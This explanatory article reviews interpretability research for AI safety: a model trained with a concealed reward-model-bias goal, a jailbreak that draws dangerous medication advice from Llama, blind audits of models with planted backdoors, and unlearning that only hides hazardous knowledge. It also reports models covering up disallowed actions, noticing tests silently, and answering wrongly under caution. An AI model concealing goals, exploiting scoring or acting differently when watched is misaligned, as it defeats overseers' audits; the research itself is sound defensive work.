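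Both uses have become more urgent. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey says that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

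### A model with a secret goal

In the 2025 study that traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic also examined a version of the model with a hidden goal. This version was trained on documents describing supposed biases in the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training. It then learned to write whatever those biases would favour, and it avoided revealing this when asked.

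One supposed reward-model bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When the model wrote such a verse, the attribution graph led back to features representing reward-model biases. Suppressing these features removed the verse. They were also active in conversations unrelated to the biases, which suggests that training had built the goal into the model's representation of the assistant character.

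This result traces a pathway from a concealed goal to a particular output, and an intervention supports the connection. But Anthropic had trained the model to have this goal, so the researchers knew what to look for. The features' constant activity is more encouraging for an auditor, who might notice these features in an ordinary conversation without guessing which request would trigger the behaviour.

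The same study compared the model's written reasoning with the computation behind it. In some graphs the model carried out the steps it described. In others it made them up, or worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested.

### What made a jailbreak work

An automated search found a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. The search's developers tried 150 variants with similar meanings, and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0 to 88.5 percent. Arora and colleagues investigated why the wording mattered so much using ADAG, which groups neurons by what influences them and what they influence.

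They traced each variant from the last token before the model's reply and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. On the original prompt, they then multiplied each group's activations by 0 or 2 and generated 50 replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply was harmful. These are the results for five groups, under the labels that ADAG wrote:

| Group | Neurons | Harmful replies when silenced | Harmful replies when doubled |
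|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | – | 28% | 28% |
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first group responds to the mention of pills and makes a safe reply more likely. The second responds to a word the user used to complain about earlier advice, and makes a safe reply less likely. Across the variants, harmful answers were rarer where the first group had more attribution (a correlation of −0.70) and more common where the second did (0.71). The earlier study measured the rates of harmful answers without any steering, so these correlations are separate evidence for the two groups' roles.

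The other labels are much less reliable. Silencing the group labelled "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful replies, while silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Someone who relied on these two labels to make the model safer would have adjusted both groups in the wrong direction.

The groups are also more useful for diagnosing harmful replies than for preventing them. Doubling the pills group lowered the share of harmful replies only from 28 to 20 percent, which could be chance with 50 replies. Silencing the "urgent medication reminders" group lowered it to zero, but Arora and colleagues suspect that this group handles following instructions in general, so silencing it might also make harmless answers worse.

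Caution can also cause failures. In a November 2025 update, Goel and colleagues studied 129 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered perfectly when asked plainly. When they framed the questions as part of something harmful, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. After tracing the causes of the errors, they changed a single learned feature, which raised accuracy to 93 percent. The model evidently still had the information to answer most of the questions. Without the intervention, an evaluator could have mistaken its wrong answers for ignorance.

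### Neurons as detectors

Much of the recent safety work on neurons doesn't trace pathways. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, for example, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons by what activates them and what they write, then tested them as tools.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons' write vectors worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

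A team that already has good labelled examples should therefore probably train a classifier. Using neurons is more attractive when nobody has collected examples of the behaviour yet, because it requires no training or labels.

### Finding planted behaviours

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They found that finetuning tends to reuse neurons for the functions they already had, so neuron descriptions that an auditor has for the original model should still mostly apply.

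To test whether such comparisons help, they ran a blind audit of 68 finetuned models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and ten were clean controls. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the details. Some of the models held false beliefs, some exploited flaws in how they were scored, and some gave hints about a secret word while refusing to reveal it. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and examined each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools:

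| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

The rise from 61 to 75 percent, about 24 more correct audits out of 174, is the fairest measure of what neuron readings add, because the second auditor could already use the model's internals. One model talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the model's outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

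These percentages cover only models with something to find, so they don't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, although it had a description of each model's training to grade against.

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models finetuned on one narrow subject and measured how that training changed their activations on the first few tokens of random text. When the researchers added this change to a model's activations to steer it, the model wrote text resembling its finetuning data. A harmful tendency that develops gradually during broad training might leave no such trace, and comparing the model with an earlier version would also reveal thousands of unrelated changes.

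### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning is training intended to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers usually check whether it worked with a multiple-choice test. If accuracy falls to 25 percent on questions with four options, the model appears to be guessing.

Shone and Dunlap checked 23 unlearned models in another way, using WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 questions on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking it for a letter. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning, 新智元 reports.

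Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. For two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing only that shift raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. Removing one direction shared by all the questions can't add hundreds of separate answers, so the models must have kept much of the knowledge. A model could sometimes rank an answer first because of its wording, without knowing the fact, but this increase is harder to explain that way.

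In several other models, the researchers reset a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. This is slightly weaker evidence because resetting neurons restores something from the original model.

The methods hid knowledge in two main ways. Some, including those that looked most successful on the ordinary test, made cybersecurity text disrupt the model's internal computation, much as a backdoor trigger would. Four others, gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, blocked the answer near the output. The correct answer seemed to emerge partway through the layers and then lost its lead shortly before the end. These four methods raised the activations of neurons that are active on all text, typically by 3 to 50 times and by up to several hundred times for TAR.

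This second account comes close to a pathway because it describes where the answer forms and what later overrides it. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, and accuracy on other, unrelated facts recovered to 88 percent of its original level. Their experiment showed, without examining the models' internals, that the knowledge was recoverable. The neuron study helps explain what had been suppressing it. The distinction between hidden and deleted knowledge matters to developers planning to release a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can alter them.

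### The cost of reading a pathway

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. A safety check that fails on about three-quarters of prompts can still uncover a problem, but finding no problem is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Each graph also takes a few hours to read, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's announcement of the study.

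Each graph explains the choice of one token. At three hours per graph, tracing every token of a 500-token answer would take 1,500 hours, most of a working year, so someone has to decide which tokens matter. That is difficult with an agent that works for hours, because the decision that led to a harmful action may come thousands of tokens before it. Frozen attention makes this harder, because the graph can't show why a head attended to a particular earlier step.

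ADAG removes some of the labour by tracing and labelling neurons automatically, but its misleading labels in the medication case suggest that someone still has to check them by intervention.

All of these methods also require access to the weights, and comparing neurons before and after finetuning requires the weights of both models. Outside researchers can therefore study Llama this way, but they depend on the developer to study a closed model.

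### What auditors used in 2026

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used natural language autoencoders, a method that doesn't follow pathways. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information in the activation.

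During the audit, these descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team confirmed the audit findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the descriptions outperformed the baselines.

This helps with the first hope, seeing reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and the result takes minutes to read instead of hours. It helps less with the second, because a description might show that a model treats a prompt as a possible test, but it doesn't trace which words led to this or which later neurons it affected. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, adds that the describing model can describe reasoning that never occurred in the original model.

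### Should practical tasks be the test?

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped fully reverse-engineering models as its main aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure their progress by experiment. They propose choosing a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, before moving to more complex ones only if those fail. They still leave room for curiosity-driven work, provided researchers limit the time they spend on it and eventually validate it on a proxy task.

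Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested. Simple steering of the model's activations worked better than complex methods. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

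One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replies that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted what mechanics and evolution would make possible. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how methods are judged. Interpretability methods require more resources, and if researchers compare them only with less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals, they will keep whatever work scores well, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

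Cammarata's more direct answer is that full understanding looks less hopeless than it did. If a network's own neurons are mostly legible, researchers can study them immediately, using AI agents to run large numbers of experiments. Each explanation would then take less effort, which would weaken one of the main practical objections to tracing.

Anthropic's team has nevertheless moved closer to DeepMind's position. Lindsey says the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models and now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour is one of the two main applications of the team's work, so the change doesn't rule out tracing pathways.

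The pragmatic standard seems right for claims about safety, though not for deciding what to study. Neuron readings have some support by that standard, because they improved an audit in which the auditor already had simpler tools. The case for pathways is weaker. In the medication example, a simpler method would be to delete or replace one word of the prompt at a time and count the harmful replies. This might well have identified the same two words that ADAG's main groups respond to, without access to the model's neurons. In that case, tracing would be worth the extra work only if it explained something the word test couldn't, such as why the same word is harmless in another prompt.
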